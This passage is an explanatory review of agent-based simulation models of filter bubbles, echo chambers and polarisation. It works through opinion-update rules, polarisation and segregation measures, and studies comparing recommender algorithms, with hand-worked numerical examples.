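# Agent-based models of filter bubbles and echo chambers, and which interventions reduce polarisation

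## What are filter bubbles, echo chambers and agent-based models?

A filter bubble forms when personalised selection leaves an internet user seeing mostly agreeable or familiar content. An echo chamber is a group of like-minded people who are linked mostly to one another and reinforce the views they share. Many writers blame both for political polarisation, in which a population's opinions spread apart or split. Researchers examine this claim partly with agent-based models, which are computer simulations where many agents follow simple rules and the researcher observes how the group behaves.

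The internet activist Eli Pariser coined "filter bubble" around 2010 and used it as the title of a 2011 book. He described a loop, which Figà Talamanca and Arfini (2022) set out step by step in *Through the Newsfeed Glass*. A user engages with some posts, and the platform's algorithm infers a preference and supplies more of the same. Pariser's example is a Facebook user who has friends on the left and on the right but clicks a little more often on posts from the left. Her news feed fills with those posts and loses the ones from the right, although she has kept all her friends. Pariser called the result "a unique universe of information for each of us".

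The term "echo chamber", in the sense used here, comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. He worried about communities that people build for themselves by connecting with those who agree with them and shutting out those who don't. Such communities can form offline and without any algorithm, though Sunstein thought the internet would make them far larger.

A filter bubble comes from what an algorithm selects for one person, while an echo chamber comes from who is linked to whom across a network. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) uses this distinction to sort 144 articles, treating filter bubbles as an outcome for individuals and echo chambers as an outcome for the system. It also criticises the literature on social media for often swapping the terms. A new ranking would fix the one-sided feed of someone with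 varied friends if the old ranking hid half of them, but someone whose friends all agree gets a one-sided feed even in chronological order.

We can't tell from either definition whether real platforms put people in filter bubbles or echo chambers. Figà Talamanca and Arfini think most empirical studies found very little seclusion caused by algorithms.

### The parts of an agent-based model

Each agent in an agent-based model represents a user and holds an opinion, usually a number from -1 to +1, with 0 as neutral. Some recent simulations use language-model agents, whose posts and reactions are written by a large language model. A network determines which agents are linked. It may be complete (everyone is linked to everyone), random, built around a few heavily followed hubs, or copied from real ties on a platform.

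An exposure rule determines which opinions an agent sees in each round. In the simplest models, an agent sees the opinions of all its contacts every round. In a model of a social media platform, exposure depends partly on a recommender, the algorithm that picks the posts or accounts a user sees. An update rule then sets the agent's new opinion based on what it saw. The computer repeats exposure and updating until opinions stop changing or the simulation reaches the researcher's time limit. The researcher then summarises the final opinions as a number, such as a degree of polarisation.

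In these models, the exposure rule represents Pariser's filter bubble and the network represents Sunstein's echo chamber. The models suit the subject partly because a researcher can change either one while holding the other fixed. Much of the older theory has no separate exposure rule. Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics*, define a model by its network, its starting opinions, its update function, and whether all agents or only some update at each step.

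An agent-based model can show that a few rules are enough to produce a pattern. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2025) call this "generative sufficiency" in *Opinion dynamics*. To find out whether real people follow the same rules, a researcher has to estimate the model's parameters from data and test its predictions.

### Three update rules

The field grew out of a problem with early models of social influence, which nearly always ended in universal agreement. In 1964 the psychologist Robert Abelson asked "what on earth one must assume" to get two opposed camps instead. Hegselmann and Krause's *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* quotes his question.

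The rule that causes the trouble is averaging, known as the DeGroot model after the statistician Morris DeGroot, who published it in 1974. Write $x_i(t)$ for the opinion of agent $i$ in round $t$, and $a_{ij}$ for the weight that agent $i$ gives to agent $j$. The weights are never negative, and each agent's weights add up to 1. Then

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j(t)$$

With equal weights for all contacts, an agent adopts the average opinion of its neighbours in the network. *How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics* (Musco, Ugander and colleagues, 2021) restates the result that all agents end up with the same opinion if ties run both ways and the network is connected, meaning that a chain of ties links every pair of agents. The exception is a network that divides into two halves with ties only between the halves and none inside them. The shared opinion is the average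 of the starting opinions, weighted by how many contacts each agent has. A single tie between two opposing groups is therefore enough to bring them to agreement eventually, and they stay apart permanently only if the modeller removes every tie between them.

Otherwise, disagreement can last only if the weights agents give each other's opinions change over time. Hegselmann and Krause give an example with two agents, one of whom never changes its opinion, while the other grows more stubborn with each round. If the second agent gives the first a weight of $1/t$ in round $t$, starting from round 2, its opinion still converges to the first agent's. If the weight shrinks faster, as $1/t^2$, its opinion moves only halfway.

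Bounded confidence ties the weights to the opinions themselves. An agent listens only to those whose opinions lie within a fixed distance of its own, the confidence bound $\epsilon$. In the version by the philosopher Rainer Hegselmann and the mathematician Ulrich Krause, every agent takes the plain average of all the opinions within its bound, its own included:

$$x_i(t+1) = \frac{\sum_{j \in S_i} x_j(t)}{|S_i|}, \qquad S_i = \{\, j : |x_j(t) - x_i(t)| \le \epsilon \,\}$$

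Here $S_i$ is the set of agents within the bound of agent $i$ in round $t$, and $|S_i|$ is its size. On a network, the set includes only the agent's contacts within the bound. *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* (2023) splits the rule into who is visible, who is similar enough to count, and how the agent combines the opinions that remain. This split is useful because a recommender affects visibility and the bound affects similarity, but either can stop the same agents from influencing agent $i$.

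The other well-known version works by chance meetings. Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, draw two agents at random in each step. If their opinions differ by less than a threshold $d$, both move towards each other:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \mu\,(x_j - x_i), \qquad x_j \leftarrow x_j + \mu\,(x_i - x_j)$$

The parameter $\mu$ can be at most 0.5, at which point the two people meet in the middle. If their opinions differ by more than $d$, neither changes. Deffuant and colleagues explain that such people "do not even bother to discuss", whether from lack of understanding, conflicting interests or social pressure. *Interacting Agents and Continuous Opinions Dynamics*, the follow-up paper by Weisbuch, Deffuant and colleagues, gives European farmers and their greener practices as its motivation, not social media.

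The size of the threshold matters most. Weisbuch and colleagues started up to 2,000 agents with opinions spread evenly between 0 and 1. With a threshold $d$ above about 0.3, all of them converged on one opinion in the middle. Below that, they split into clusters, and the number of clusters was roughly the whole part of $1/(2d)$, so a threshold of 0.2 gives two. Each cluster absorbs the agents within $d$ on either side, so the remaining clusters are about $2d$ apart. At the start, intermediate opinions link even the most distant agents. But where opinions happen to be slightly denser, agents pull their neighbours in, until the gaps between clusters are empty and the clusters can no longer influence each other.

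A few open-minded agents can undo this. In one run, Weisbuch and colleagues gave 192 agents a threshold of 0.2 and 8 agents a threshold of 0.4. Two opinion clusters formed near 0.35 and 0.75 and appeared stable. But the eight agents stayed around the middle, where they influenced and were influenced by both clusters. The clusters gradually moved together and merged after about 60 interactions per agent.

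The Friedkin-Johnsen rule produces lasting disagreement in another way, by keeping each agent partly attached to its first opinion. Let $g_i$, between 0 and 1, be the strength of that attachment:

$$x_i(t+1) = g_i\, x_i(0) + (1 - g_i)\sum_j a_{ij}\, x_j(t)$$

The model reduces to DeGroot's when $g_i = 0$ for everyone, and an agent with $g_i = 1$ never changes its opinion. Shirzadi and colleagues write the rule with a susceptibility $\lambda_i$, which is $1 - g_i$. Hegselmann and Krause reproduce an example with four people who start at 25, 25, 75 and 85, the third of whom ignores everyone else. Under pure averaging, all four would finish at 75, the third person's opinion. Under Friedkin-Johnsen, they settle at 60, 60, 75 and 75. Provided enough influence flows between the agents, they reach full agreement only if all those with some attachment to their initial opinions agreed at the start.

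In all three rules, an agent's new opinion is an average of opinions that agents hold or once held, so no agent can move past the most extreme position present at the start. Modelling movement beyond that range requires a different rule, such as repulsive influence, in which contact with a distant opinion pushes an agent further away from it.

### One round by hand

Suppose five agents have opinions of -0.9, -0.6, 0, 0.5 and 0.8, every agent can see all the others, and the confidence bound is 0.4.

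The agents at -0.9 and -0.6 are 0.3 apart, close enough to influence each other, so both move to their average, -0.75. The agents at 0.5 and 0.8 are also 0.3 apart, and both move to 0.65. The agent at 0 stays where it is because the nearest opinions on either side, -0.6 and 0.5, are too far away to influence it. After one round the opinions are -0.75, -0.75, 0, 0.65 and 0.65.

A second round changes nothing. Three groups remain, each more than 0.4 from the next, so agents in different groups no longer influence each other. *On the Convergence of an Opinion-Action Coevolution Model with Bounded Confidence* (2026) restates the theorem that the Hegselmann-Krause model always stops after a finite number of rounds, and that any two final opinions either coincide or lie further apart than the bound. Random meetings under Deffuant's rule would lead these five agents to the same outcome. With thousands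 of agents spread evenly, however, the $1/(2d)$ rule predicts two clusters, since a bound of 0.4 on a scale from -1 to +1 equals 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The third group forms here because, with only five agents, the middle one happens to have nobody close by.

Without the bound, every agent averages all five opinions, which sum to -0.2, so they all reach -0.04 in one round. In the Friedkin-Johnsen model with $g_i = 0.5$ and equal weights, each agent settles halfway between its initial opinion and that average.

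| Rule | Final opinions | Variance | Mean distance from neutral | Sarle's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | -0.9, -0.6, 0, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Averaging, no bound | all -0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | undefined |
| Bounded confidence, 0.4 | -0.75, -0.75, 0, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Friedkin-Johnsen, half attached | -0.47, -0.32, -0.02, 0.23, 0.38 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.69 |

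### Measuring polarisation and segregation

Did bounded confidence polarise the five agents? The table has three answers.

Variance is the mean squared distance of the opinions from their average. It is 0 when everyone agrees and, on this scale, 1 when half the population sits at each end. An even spread of opinions gives one third, which Starnini and colleagues consider a sensible dividing line between consensus and polarisation. The five agents start above that line at 0.41 and finish at 0.39, so polarisation fell slightly by this measure.

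Extremisation is the mean distance of opinions from the neutral point. It stays at exactly 0.56 because each pair averaged on its own side of zero. This measure can also mislead, since a population in which everyone holds +1 scores the maximum despite having no disagreement.

Sarle's coefficient is a test for two-peaked distributions. It takes the squared skewness (lopsidedness) of the opinions, adds 1, and divides by their kurtosis, which increases as the tails get heavier. Two equal camps score 1 if everyone within each camp holds the same opinion. The five agents' score rises from 0.69 to 0.80, so polarisation increased by this measure.

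The rise matches the list of opinions, where the members of each group have moved closer together and the gaps between the nearest members of neighbouring groups have grown from 0.6 and 0.5 to 0.75 and 0.65. Variance misses this because, as *The Wasserstein Bipolarization Index* (2024) explains, it always drops when neighbouring opinions merge at their common average. A researcher who uses variance alone will record the formation of tight camps as a small fall in polarisation.

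Musco and colleagues use two populations of six people to argue against measuring polarisation by variance. In one, opinions are evenly spaced at -1, -0.6, -0.2, 0.2, 0.6 and 1, and in the other, three people hold 0.5 and three hold -0.5. The evenly spaced population has the larger variance, 0.47 against 0.25, but few people would call it more polarised. Sarle's coefficient is higher for the two camps, at 1 against 0.58. Musco and colleagues then ran the plain DeGroot model on several networks, including Facebook friendships at two American universities. The spread of opinions shrank, as it must in this model, but the average share of a person's contacts on the same side of the mean as that person rose in every network. They conclude that the fault may have been in the definition of polarisation rather than in the averaging model.

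The measures Musco and colleagues favour ignore scale by design, which is a problem for some purposes because two camps at +0.01 and -0.01 count as just as polarised as two camps at +1 and -1. The last row of the table shows a milder case, in which every opinion has moved halfway to the average but Sarle's coefficient is unchanged. This may be acceptable when studying whether people perceive two sides, and Musco and colleagues cite evidence that perceptions do follow group structure. Variance is a better guide to how far apart the sides are on a policy. Pappalardo and colleagues mention at least twelve definitions of polarisation, so the first thing to check in any simulation result is which one the researchers used.

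All these measures concern positions, not affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the other political side. Surveys usually measure this hostility by asking people to rate parties and their supporters on a "thermometer" from 0 to 100. The three update rules have no variable for it.

Segregation is the degree to which network ties join agents with similar opinions, and it is the natural measure of an echo chamber. Starnini and colleagues compute it as the correlation between each agent's opinion and the average opinion of its contacts. This measure is uninformative for the example as it stands, because every agent has a tie to every other. If the five agents, at their starting opinions, instead have ties only to the agents next to them in the order from -0.9 to 0.8, the correlation is above 0.99. If they form a ring in the order -0.9, 0.5, -0.6, 0.8, 0, with a tie between each agent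 and the next, it is -0.81. The opinions, and so their variance, are the same in both networks. Some authors use "network segregation" in a weaker sense, for a network that divides into clusters whether or not the clusters differ in opinion. An echo chamber requires both clusters and a difference in opinion between them.

Segregation can also barely change while other measures of polarisation do. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) simulated societies of language-model agents with different mixes of personality and measured polarisation in six ways. Sarle's bimodality coefficient rose by 0.12 when the agents were highly agreeable and fell by 0.09 when they were disagreeable. The correlation of opinions along follower ties, which measures segregation, averaged -0.02 over all runs with the main model, and no mix of personalities shifted it by more than 0.024.

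## Can echo chambers form without a recommender?

Under bounded confidence, a population can split into separate groups without any recommender, because each agent ignores opinions too far from its own. These agents read one another's opinions directly, whereas social media users mostly see news stories and posts that someone published and other people shared. *The triple-filter bubble* (Geschke, Lorenz and Holtz, 2019) models these items, and each agent's opinion is the average of the items it remembers.

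The three filters of the title work at different levels. The individual filter is cognitive, in that people take in information that fits what they already think and ignore the rest. The social filter is the agent's circle of friends, whose posts it sees. The technological filter is a recommender that picks items for each agent. Geschke and colleagues simulated twelve scenarios with different filters. Lorenz's *On Communicative Mechanisms Producing Filter Bubbles* covers several of the variations, including the same news for everyone, posting between friends, agents who swap friends, agents who accept a wider range of items, and technological filters on new items.

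### The triple-filter-bubble model, step by step

*Filter bubbles in an agent-based model where agents update their worldviews* (Lorenz and Gunes, 2025) restates the model in a simpler form with no recommender. Opinions have two dimensions, each running from -1 to +1, which could represent economic and cultural views. Agents start at random positions with empty memories. Friendships are mutual, and agents have 20 friends on average.

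1. One new item appears somewhere in the opinion space, and every agent sees it, as if it were on the national news.
2. If the researcher has switched posting on, each agent sends its friends one random item from its memory.
3. An agent accepts an item if it lies within 0.3 of the agent's own position, a distance that Lorenz and Gunes call the latitude of acceptance. It ignores anything further away.
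4. An agent whose memory is full, at 20 items, forgets one at random.
5. Each agent whose memory has changed moves to the average position of the items it now remembers.

Suppose an agent remembers three items, at (0.1, 0.2), (0.3, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.5). Its opinion is their average, (0.2, 0.3). A new item at (0.4, 0.4) is 0.22 away, so the agent accepts it and moves to (0.25, 0.325). If the item had been at (0.5, 0.5), it would have been 0.36 away, and the agent's opinion would not have changed.

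The latitude is a circle of radius 0.3, which covers only about 7% of the space. If new items are spread evenly, an agent away from the edges accepts roughly one in fourteen and needs about 280 steps to fill its memory from the news alone. Without posting, agents never see each other. Those who start close together can still converge, because they accept many of the same items and so move towards similar averages.

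### How reposting closes the groups

Lorenz and Gunes compare two runs with identical parameters, one without posting and one with it. Without posting, the agents form loose clusters, and shared items still connect everyone indirectly. With posting, the clusters turn into pronounced filter bubbles.

By chance, one part of the opinion space has slightly more agents than the others. These agents remember and post items close to their own opinions, so those items appear more often in other agents' feeds. Agents at the edge of the crowd accept the items and move inwards, which makes the crowd denser and its items even more common.

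Items that lie between two groups could hold them together, because two agents up to 0.6 apart can both accept an item halfway between them. But an agent with 20 friends sees about 21 items per step when posting is on, and only one of them is new. Lorenz and Gunes write that bridging items "drown" in the reposts.

Faster turnover in memory probably explains part of this. While friends' items are still scattered evenly, an agent accepts about 1.4 reposts per step, compared with 0.07 news items. Reposts therefore replace its whole memory in around 14 steps, whereas news alone would take around 280. A bridging item soon drops out of memory unless agents keep posting it, and agents in a dense group mostly post items from near the group's middle.

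In this model, the social network separates the groups by recirculating old items, even if friends aren't like-minded. Lorenz and Gunes illustrate the mechanism with one run of each kind, which is too few to show how often the groups separate or how far. They plan to repeat the test with language-model agents. *Segregation Before Polarization* (2026) adds some support. Its simulations combine reposting with recommenders, and the echo chambers also look very different depending on whether agents can repost.

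### Clusters, bubbles and echo chambers

The 2019 paper and the 2025 restatement seem to disagree. In 2019, Geschke and colleagues concluded that echo chambers emerge even without social or technological filters, if information comes from central channels that reach a large part of the population. In 2025, Lorenz, who worked on both papers, wrote with Gunes that a social network can be essential for filter bubbles to emerge. Both can be right because one paper uses a stricter criterion than the other.

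Lorenz's slides define three distances for each agent. The average distance to the items in its memory measures a "cognitive bubble", the average distance to other agents who remember at least one of the same items measures an "info-sharer bubble", and the average distance to friends measures a "social bubble". Lorenz and Gunes say that filter bubbles tend to exist when the distance to info-sharers is smaller than the distance to remembered items. For example, an agent whose items are 0.2 away on average is in a bubble if its info-sharers are 0.1 away, but not if they are 0.4 away, because some of its items then also reach people with quite different views.

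The loose clusters in the run without posting fail this test, since shared items still link agents across the gaps. They may well count as echo chambers if visible clustering is enough. Geschke and colleagues' wording suggests that echo chambers come in degrees, since they report that adding social and technological filters made the echo chambers "even more distinct and less interconnected".

*Logics of Filter Bubbles* (Li and Yan, 2026) defines a bubble as a group that meets two conditions. The group has cohesion if no two members differ by more than some distance $\varepsilon$, and separation if every outsider differs from every member by more than a larger distance $\eta$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2 and $\eta$ at 0.4, ten agents within 0.2 of each other form a bubble if the nearest outsider is 0.5 away, but not if an outsider is 0.3 from any of them. The paper reserves the term "filter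 bubble" for a bubble that forms or persists under a personalised feed, so a run in which everyone sees the same news and nobody posts can't contain one, however tight its clusters get.

The groups that form in the simplified model may not be echo chambers in the sense of like-minded people linked mostly to one another, because agents never change friends. Agents in the same group remember the same items, but an agent may keep friends in another group whose posts it now always ignores. A measure of segregation along friendship ties could therefore miss the split entirely. Lorenz lists changing friends as an extension of the model.

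### Agents that make no reasoning errors

The agents in the triple-filter-bubble model reject information that doesn't suit them, which looks like a flaw in their reasoning. Madsen, Bailey and Pilditch (2018) asked in *Large networks of rational agents form persistent echo chambers* whether agents without such flaws would avoid echo chambers.

Their agents estimate a quantity whose true value is 0.5. Each agent begins with five noisy samples centred on the truth, takes the average as its belief and uses the spread to set its uncertainty. After that, agents learn only from each other. They report their beliefs honestly, trust what they hear completely, never forget anything and update by Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief given new evidence.

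The agents choose whom to hear from. An agent with belief $\mu$ and uncertainty $\sigma$ exchanges information only with agents whose beliefs lie between $\mu - \beta\sigma$ and $\mu + \beta\sigma$, where a larger $\beta$ makes the agent more open-minded. This confidence bound narrows as the agent becomes more certain, and Madsen and colleagues call the resulting loss of contacts pruning.

An agent with belief 0.7, uncertainty 0.2 and $\beta = 1$ listens to beliefs from 0.5 to 0.9, so it can hear from someone who holds the truth. Talking to agents with similar beliefs makes it more confident. Once its uncertainty has halved to 0.1, it listens only to beliefs from 0.6 to 0.8, which excludes everyone who holds the truth.

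Madsen and colleagues varied $\beta$ from 0.1 to 2 and also ran the model without pruning. In one version, 1,000 agents sat at random points on a grid and could search 5%, 10% or all of it for contacts. In the other, 50, 100 or 1,000 agents formed a scale-free network, in which a few agents had very many contacts and most had few. The team ran each combination 100 times.

Beliefs usually settled within 50 rounds and tended towards 0.5, but some agents ended up certain of a wrong value. This problem was worse in larger networks, because an agent with an extreme belief could nearly always find others to support it. This happened even when agents could reach the whole population and were fairly open-minded ($\beta = 2$). In small networks, the most selective agents often found too few like-minded contacts to become very confident. Over time, beliefs within a group moved closer together while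 the groups moved further apart.

The population had enough information to get the answer right, but the pruning rule stopped agents from pooling it. A thousand agents with five samples each hold 5,000 samples, and the average of all of these would typically be about 32 times closer to the truth than one agent's own average.

That makes "error-free" a slightly generous description. Madsen and colleagues defend pruning on the grounds that people tend to favour media that match their ideology, and that continuing to re-examine a question one considers settled would be inefficient. Both are good reasons to include the rule in a model of people, but Bayes' theorem doesn't tell anyone to skip evidence because of its content. The result shows that echo chambers can form without mistakes in how people weigh the evidence they hear. It doesn't show whether they would form among agents who didn't select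 their evidence at all.

### Contrarians and truthful broadcasts

Madsen and colleagues then tried two ways to break up the echo chambers. In the first, they added "Socratic" agents, who share information only with agents whose views are far from their own but close enough that their ranges of belief still overlap. They measured the effect with "belief purity", which is 1 minus the average difference in belief across the network's ties. When a fifth of the population was Socratic, purity fell by only about 2%. With the most selective agents, at $\beta = 0.1$, it didn't fall at all.

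The second was a public information campaign. Every 5, 10 or 20 rounds, a broadcast gave every agent the true value, 0.5, and all of them updated on it, even those who would have ignored another agent with the same view. Madsen and colleagues report the results for the most selective agents, as the hardest test. The broadcasts reduced the number of agents with extreme beliefs, and more frequent broadcasts reduced it further.

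Some agents held on to wrong beliefs anyway. Each broadcast lowered their confidence less than the one before, and by the end of the simulation the effect was negligible. An agent that has heard hundreds of confirming reports gives a contrary report very little weight, so a broadcast helps agents new to the network the most.

The broadcast is close to a best case for fact-checking because its message is always true, reaches everyone and meets no distrust. Real campaigns have none of these advantages in full, so they should do worse if the model's mechanism is right. But a real campaign can offer new arguments and evidence, while the broadcast repeats one number.

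### A single wave of messages

To form echo chambers, Madsen's agents need many rounds of conversation and the freedom to drop contacts. *Cascades across networks are sufficient for the formation of echo chambers* (Fränken and Pilditch, 2021) removes both conditions. Each of its 1,000 agents has fixed ties to its nearest neighbours in a two-dimensional space, and a message passes through the network once. An agent that receives the message judges the sender's expertise and honesty by how many of its neighbours take the sender's side. It then updates its belief and tells its neighbours whether it is for or against the claim.

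Echo chambers formed under these rules too. No agent refuses to hear a distant view, but an agent whose friends already lean one way finds a sender on that side more credible. A view that reaches a neighbourhood early can therefore remain dominant there. The set-up makes this more likely, because agents who live close together share many friends. Fränken and Pilditch's agents also judge a sender by its friends, which is reasonable when they know nothing else about the sender but can mislead them if those friends all got their view from the same source.

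### Confirmation bias without any contact

Lefebvre, Deroy and Bahrami (2024), in *The roots of polarization in the individual reward system*, went further and removed all interaction between agents. They simulated 10,000 agents choosing between two equally good "objects", which could be policies, parties or brands. Every day for 90 days, each agent states which object it prefers and then receives one piece of news about each, good (+1) or bad (-1) with equal probability.

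The agent keeps a value for each object and moves it towards the news by a fraction of the distance, called the learning rate. Confirmation bias means that this rate is higher for news that supports the agent's stated preference ($\alpha_c$) than for news against it ($\alpha_d$). Supporting news is either good news about the favoured object or bad news about the other. With $\alpha_c = 0.3$ and $\alpha_d = 0.1$, an agent that values its favourite at 0.2 raises that value to 0.44 after good news but lowers it only to 0.08 after bad news.

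For an agent that sticks with one favourite, the value settles on average where gains and losses balance:

$$\alpha_c(1 - Q) = \alpha_d(1 + Q), \qquad Q = \frac{\alpha_c - \alpha_d}{\alpha_c + \alpha_d}$$

The other object settles at $-Q$, so the gap between the two is $2Q$. The table shows this gap and the size of its day-to-day fluctuations, both calculated from the update rule, for the four settings that Lefebvre and colleagues defined.

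| Confirmation bias | $\alpha_c$ | $\alpha_d$ | Average gap | Standard deviation of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Low | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| Moderate | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.36 |
| High | 0.35 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.21 |

When the bias is low, an ordinary run of bad luck can carry an agent across zero to the other side, but when it is high, the gap is seven standard deviations wide and agents hardly ever switch. In the simulations, low bias gave no clear polarisation, moderate bias gave more, and high bias produced two distinct groups. When Lefebvre and colleagues gave the agents different starting attitudes, the side an agent ended up on depended mostly on its starting attitude, while the strength of its bias determined how extreme it became.

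They also tested selective exposure. In the echo chamber version, an agent joins the chamber after stating the same preference eight times in a row. Its chance of receiving confirming news then rises from 50% towards 100% as the chamber's share of the population grows. If half the population belongs, the chance is 75%, which by the same balance widens the average gap at moderate bias from 1.0 to 1.6. In the filter bubble version, the chance of good news about an object equals the share of the agent's past statements that favoured it. In both versions, attitudes became more extreme, and did so sooner.

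In a final test, news about one object could only be neutral or good from day 90, making it clearly the better choice. With moderate bias alone, no extremists remained on the losing side after another 90 days. Under the update rule, the average gap for supporters of the worse object shrinks from 1.0 to 0.25, which is small enough for chance to make them switch sides. With high bias, the gap shrinks only to about 0.6 and fluctuates less, and an extreme group survived. Extremists also survived at moderate bias when the simulation included echo chambers or filter bubbles, and the group was larger with filter bubbles. An echo chamber has less influence as members leave, whereas an agent in a filter bubble keeps getting news that matches its own history.

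Lefebvre and colleagues took the moderate learning rates from averages fitted to people in laboratory experiments, which gives the model a stronger empirical basis than most. But those experiments involved learning which choices bring rewards, and people may not learn about immigration policy at the same rates. The agents also have no ties to one another, so the model can show attitudes splitting into two groups but not echo chambers forming, though such groups could plausibly become echo chambers if ties were added.

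### What switching off the recommender would leave

This suggests that removing a platform's recommender would not necessarily remove its echo chambers, because users would still skip what they disagree with and could still repost old items to their friends. It might well weaken them, since technological filters deepened divisions in the simulations by Geschke and colleagues and by Lefebvre and colleagues. This does not clear platforms of responsibility, because a repost button is also a design choice. Madsen and colleagues conclude that those who control a network's architecture should answer for the echo chambers that form on it.

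Switching off a recommender also differs from never having had one. In the model of Lefebvre and colleagues, an agent deep in a filter bubble receives almost only confirming news, and the gap between its two values approaches its maximum of 2. If the filter stopped, the update rule implies that the gap would fall to about 1.0 at moderate bias. The agent would become less extreme but very probably stay on the same side.

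## What does a recommender add?

Agents can split into closed groups without any recommender. To isolate a recommender's effect, researchers run the same model with and without one, or with recommenders that rank in different ways, and compare the results. Some recommenders change only which opinions an agent sees, while others also change the network by suggesting accounts to follow.

### Meeting similar agents more often

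Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization*, made one change to Deffuant's model of chance meetings. Their agents are more likely to meet partners who already hold similar opinions, as on a platform that shows people what they will probably like. The program draws agent $i$ at random and then picks its partner $j$ with probability

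$$p_i(j) = \frac{d_{ij}^{-\gamma}}{\sum_{k \neq i} d_{ik}^{-\gamma}}$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two opinions, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the algorithmic bias. The rest of the model follows the Deffuant model with $\mu = 0.5$, so partners within the confidence bound both move to the midpoint of their opinions.

Suppose an agent has three possible partners, at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Its chances of meeting each one are:

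| Bias $\gamma$ | Partner 0.1 away | Partner 0.2 away | Partner 0.4 away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 57% | 29% | 14% |
| 2 | 76% | 19% | 5% |

At $\gamma = 2$, the agent is 16 times as likely to meet the nearest partner as the furthest. The bias makes meetings between distant agents rarer but never impossible.

Sîrbu and colleagues simulated 500 agents with random starting opinions and ran each setting 100 times. They adjusted their count of opinion groups for size, so two equal groups count as 2, and groups of 400 and 100 count as about 1.5. They measured polarisation as the average distance between all pairs of opinions.

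Without bias, the population switches from two groups to one as the confidence bound rises from 0.25 to 0.3. Agents need a wider bound to agree when there is bias. At a bound of 0.35, the unbiased model gives a single group, but extra groups start to appear once $\gamma$ reaches 1.3. At 0.32, the average is close to two groups when $\gamma$ is 1.6. At 0.2, where the unbiased model already gives two groups, bias pushes the number towards three. The average distance between opinions also grows, mostly when a new group appears.

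Meetings between agents who are far apart but still within the bound hold a population together, and they become rare as $\gamma$ rises. With about 500 evenly spaced agents and a bound of 0.32, an agent in the middle has 24% of its meetings with agents between 0.2 and 0.32 away if meetings are random. That share drops to about 8% at $\gamma = 1$ and about 1% at $\gamma = 1.6$. Agents then gather around local centres before more distant agents can pull them away.

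Even when bias doesn't prevent agreement, it delays it. At a bound of 0.4, the population still ends as one group, but the number of interactions it needs grows roughly like $\exp(\gamma^{3.4})$. On the curve $35\exp(\gamma^{3.4})$, which Sîrbu and colleagues drew as a guide to the eye, the population needs about 35 interactions per agent with no bias, 95 at $\gamma = 1$ and 1,850 at $\gamma = 1.5$. Agreement takes longer because biased agents mostly meet others whose opinions are already close to theirs, and two agents who differ by 0.02 can close only a twentieth of the distance that two who differ by 0.4 can.

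The slowdown remains even with a bound of 1, when every agent listens to everyone and agreement is eventually certain. Several groups coexist for a long time first, so a snapshot of the population would look fragmented. Sîrbu and colleagues conclude that consensus may never appear in practice. This is plausible, but it depends on how many interactions people have before they stop discussing a topic, and the model does not specify how its time steps correspond to real time.

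### Feeds, follows and reposts in one model

These agents have no contacts to drop and face no peer pressure. Later versions of the model add contacts that agents can drop, as well as peer pressure. *Segregation Before Polarization*, by Zhao, Sasahara and Chen, simulates opinions, a network of followers and reposting together. The 500 agents follow 15 others on average and start with random opinions between -1 and +1. Each round has four steps.

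1. An agent sees the latest posts from the accounts it follows, plus 10 posts from the recommender.
2. It treats posts within 0.45 of its own opinion as concordant and moves part of the way towards their average. It ignores the others.
3. With probability $q$, it unfollows one account whose post fell outside the bound and follows the author of a recommended post that fell inside it.
4. With probability $p$, it reposts one of the concordant posts. Otherwise it posts its own opinion.

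If $\bar\tau_i$ is the average opinion of the concordant posts, the second step is

$$x_i(t+1) = x_i(t) + \alpha\,(\bar\tau_i - x_i(t))$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of social influence. Suppose an agent at 0.1 follows accounts that post 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8, and the recommender adds a post at 0.2. The post at 0.8 is too far away to count, and the other three average 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the agent moves to 0.11. It may also swap the author of the 0.8 post for the author of the 0.2 post.

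Zhao and colleagues wrote three recommenders. The random one picks posts at random from accounts the agent doesn't follow. The structure-based one finds the accounts that share the most contacts with the agent and shows their recent posts, which imitates "friends of friends" link recommendation. The opinion-based one shows the posts closest to the agent's own opinion, as an idealised form of content recommendation.

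The main experiment covered 1,024 scenarios, with 36 trials of each. It combined eight values each of $\alpha$ and $q$, four repost probabilities from 0 to 0.5, and four recommenders (the structure-based one, and the opinion-based one with three lengths of memory for old posts). Zhao and colleagues left out the random recommender because they thought it added little, so the experiment compares the two personalised recommenders with each other but not with a feed that isn't personalised.

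### Segregation first or polarisation first

Zhao and colleagues tracked two measures throughout each run. Their segregation index is the share of follow ties that join agents whose opinions are within the confidence bound of each other, rescaled so that a random network scores 0 and a fully sorted one scores 1. Their polarisation index measures the distances between all pairs of opinions, on a scale where a random population scores 0 and a population of fully separate camps scores 1.

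They then measured how segregated the network already was while polarisation was changing. Their pathway index is 0.9 if polarisation rises from 0 to 1 while segregation stays at 0.9, and 0.2 if segregation stays at 0.2. Across all runs, the index values formed two clusters with a dip near 0.6, so they classed runs above 0.6 as segregation before polarisation and the rest as polarisation before segregation.

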